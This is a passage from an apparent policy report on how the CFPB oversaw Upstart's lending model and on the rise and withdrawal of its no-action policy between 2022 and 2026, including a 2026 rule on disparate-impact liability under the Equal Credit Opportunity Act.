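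The CFPB and the monitor focused on discrimination, and their published work does not show whether an attacker could manipulate the model or poison its training data. Security reviewers might find it even harder to keep up with new versions of the model. A lender can check each version for discrimination by running it on the same past applicants and comparing approval rates, but a security tester also has to try attacks invented since the last test.

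### The end of the no-action policy

The CFPB let the policy behind Upstart's second letter expire on 30 September 2022. ICBA (2022), a trade association for community banks, reported that the CFPB believed the policy had failed to encourage innovation that benefited consumers.

In January 2025, the CFPB introduced a stricter policy, citing Upstart as an example of what had gone wrong. A letter would lapse automatically if the company changed its product so much that it no longer matched the letter's description, unless the CFPB approved an amendment first. The CFPB expected to decide within 30 days of accepting an application as complete. Companies could not advertise their letters. These rules would have made Upstart's position clearer in 2022, though the company might still have considered 30 days too long to wait.

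The new policy lasted about four months. On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, according to NCLC (2025), and Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) lists the no-action policy among them. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* reported that the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". The CFPB does not appear to have issued a replacement by early December 2026.

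The law has also changed. CFPB's *Regulations and policy* records a final rule of 22 April 2026 stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact. Upstart and its monitor had disagreed for years about how to meet the disparate-impact standard. A lawyer who assessed a lender's model under that standard in 2024 would now have to reconsider the opinion, even if the lender had not changed the model.
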